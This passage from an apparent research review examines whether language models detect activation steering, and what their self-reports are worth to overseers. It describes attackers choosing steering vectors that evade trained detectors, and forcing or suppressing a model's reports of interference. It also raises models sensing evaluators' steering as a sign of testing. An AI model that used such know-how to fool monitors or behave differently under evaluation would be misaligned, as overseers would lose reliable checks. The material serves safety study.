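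When a model reports something unusual, an overseer therefore can't tell from the report alone whether the state came from the text or from outside it. Singh and colleagues don't claim that models could never learn to distinguish the two, and they could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

#### Injected objects that a model reports seeing

Models that read images can confuse an injected concept with something in a picture. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked six such models what they saw, whether the researchers had injected a thought, and, if so, what it was. Only Gemma-3-27B named injected concepts more often than ordinary steering could explain. When the image was blank grey, it correctly reported the concept as an injected thought 35% of the time, and its false-alarm rate was 0.3%. When the image showed an unrelated object, the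 success rate fell to 3%.

The position of the injection also affected what Gemma reported as the source. When the researchers added a visual concept vector at the positions that encode the image, Gemma reported seeing the object in 47% to 49% of trials but reported an injection in at most 2%. When they used the same method on real photographs, without any mention of injected thoughts, the absent object appeared in 87% of Gemma's captions, compared with none without the injection. Someone who saw only the caption would have no reason to doubt it.

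### Models trained to detect steering

Training can make detection far more reliable. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report steering vectors for 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. The training also included clean runs, random vectors, and prompts that suggested the wrong concept. The best model detected 95.5% of the new concepts and named 71.2% of them. None of the seven models gave a false alarm on clean inputs in the main test.

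Their explanation for why a model can learn this starts from the ordinary variation in its activations. If $\Sigma$ describes that variation and someone adds the vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$, the change stands out by

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \alpha\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}.$$

Suppose activations have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 16 along the second. At strength 1, the vector $(4,0)$ has an SNR of 4, while $(0,4)$, which is just as long, has an SNR of 1. The second vector is harder to detect because the activations normally vary that much in its direction. The formula also implies that detection should improve quickly once the vector is strong enough. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate rose from 0% at strength 0.5 to 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2.

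Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested whether models trained to detect steering also resist it. They steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions. The table compares each model before and after the detection training. Steering success is the share of questions on which the model gave the intended wrong answer, averaged over six steering strengths.

| Model | Detection before | Detection after | Steering success before | Steering success after |
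|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

All five became easier to steer. Part of the increase arises because the original models broke down under strong steering. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, and an incoherent answer does not count as the intended wrong one. The trained model stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer instead. A fluent wrong answer is harder for a text monitor to spot than garbled output.

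The training also had harmful side effects. Even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after the training, up from 1% before. Gemma 2 9B's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, although applying the training's changes at 90% strength recovered some of the loss without reducing detection. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that the model converts an injected vector into a signal that it uses to report the injection, but that this signal doesn't cancel the vector's effect on other answers. Their training never rewarded the models for answering correctly while steered, so it might still be possible to train models to resist steering.

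An attacker could also choose vectors that the detector misses. The trained Gemma model detected 91% of vectors from a logistic regression probe, which pointed in similar directions to its training vectors. It detected only 1% of vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. These vectors were as long as the others but pointed in different directions. The false-alarm rate, which was zero in some tests, was 4% to 6% when the researchers injected vectors at different token positions.

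### Correcting an answer while still being steered

Some models recover from steering without special training. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and technical topics while steering them towards an unrelated concept. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate probabilities while a vector steered it towards the concept of body positions. The model started to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly correct explanation, even though the vector remained active throughout.

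Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses. The rate was below 1% in each of the other four models: Llama-3.1-8B and the 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. None of the 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised its rate to 14.8%.

The model may be making these corrections in response to its own off-topic text, without detecting the vector. As a control, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model the beginning of an off-topic answer and let it continue. It restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matched comparison, so reading the off-topic text is enough to trigger a correction. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, but only about half of the steered model's did.

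It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic after correcting itself, because the vector keeps pushing it away. McKenzie and colleagues scored how relevant the steered text was in 447 successful corrections. Steered text scored 8.7 with nothing before it, 30.4 after an on-topic passage, and 54.5 after a real correction. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the improvement. The rest may partly reflect their including only corrections that had improved the answer. The model's internal mechanisms may also contribute. Switching off 26 components associated with self-correction reduced its rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off similar, randomly chosen components did not.

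Self-correction triggered by strange text offers little protection against subtle steering. Text about body positions is obviously out of place in an answer to a probability question, but a polite request for the user's state or code that uses a different charting library wouldn't look strange to the model.

### What a self-report is worth to an overseer

Suppose an overseer asks a model about interference in 10,000 conversations, and someone has altered the activations in 100 of them. At the rates from the Qwen cache experiment after the helpful document (39.9% with altered activations, 0.8% with normal ones), the model would report interference in about 40 of the altered conversations and 79 of the normal ones. About a third of its reports would be correct, and it would miss 60 of the 100 cases. The overseer could still use the reports to decide which conversations to check first.

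Reports from Opus 4.1 could be more trustworthy, but 100 trials without a false alarm can't establish that. A model with a 3% false-alarm rate would produce no false alarms in 100 trials about one time in 20. If 100 of 10,000 cases involved an injection, a 3% rate would give the overseer about 297 false reports and 20 correct ones. A denial would be even less informative, since the model fails to report about 80% of injections even under the best conditions.

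These calculations assume that nobody is trying to influence the model's report. An attacker who can add a vector can also change the activations that produce the model's answer to the overseer. Macar and colleagues showed that this is possible when they suppressed most correct reports by resetting the gates. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues caused false reports, using a direction that made Gemma report injections in 83% of trials on images where there were none. Because the report comes from the system that was changed, it can't be an independent check like a rerun on trusted hardware. It may be more useful against accidental changes or an attacker who doesn't expect the question.

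Self-reports also haven't passed a comparable test on backdoors, where the model may have no normal state to compare with the harmful one.

#### Evaluators who steer a model

Safety testers who steer a model to reduce its awareness of being tested usually assume that it won't detect the steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa show that a short round of training can enable a model to detect it, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues show that a model can carry a detection signal without such training. A model that detects the steering could treat it as another sign of a test.

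None of these studies shows a model doing this in a safety evaluation. The models mostly reported injections after being told to expect them, and Lindsey got few convincing reports when asking without that warning. But the cache experiment shows that a model's denial isn't enough to rule the problem out. Testers can check by applying the vector they intend to use, asking the model about interference under several prompts, and looking for a "yes" signal in the middle layers. Repeating the check without the vector, and with other yes-or-no questions, would help separate detection from a general push towards "yes".
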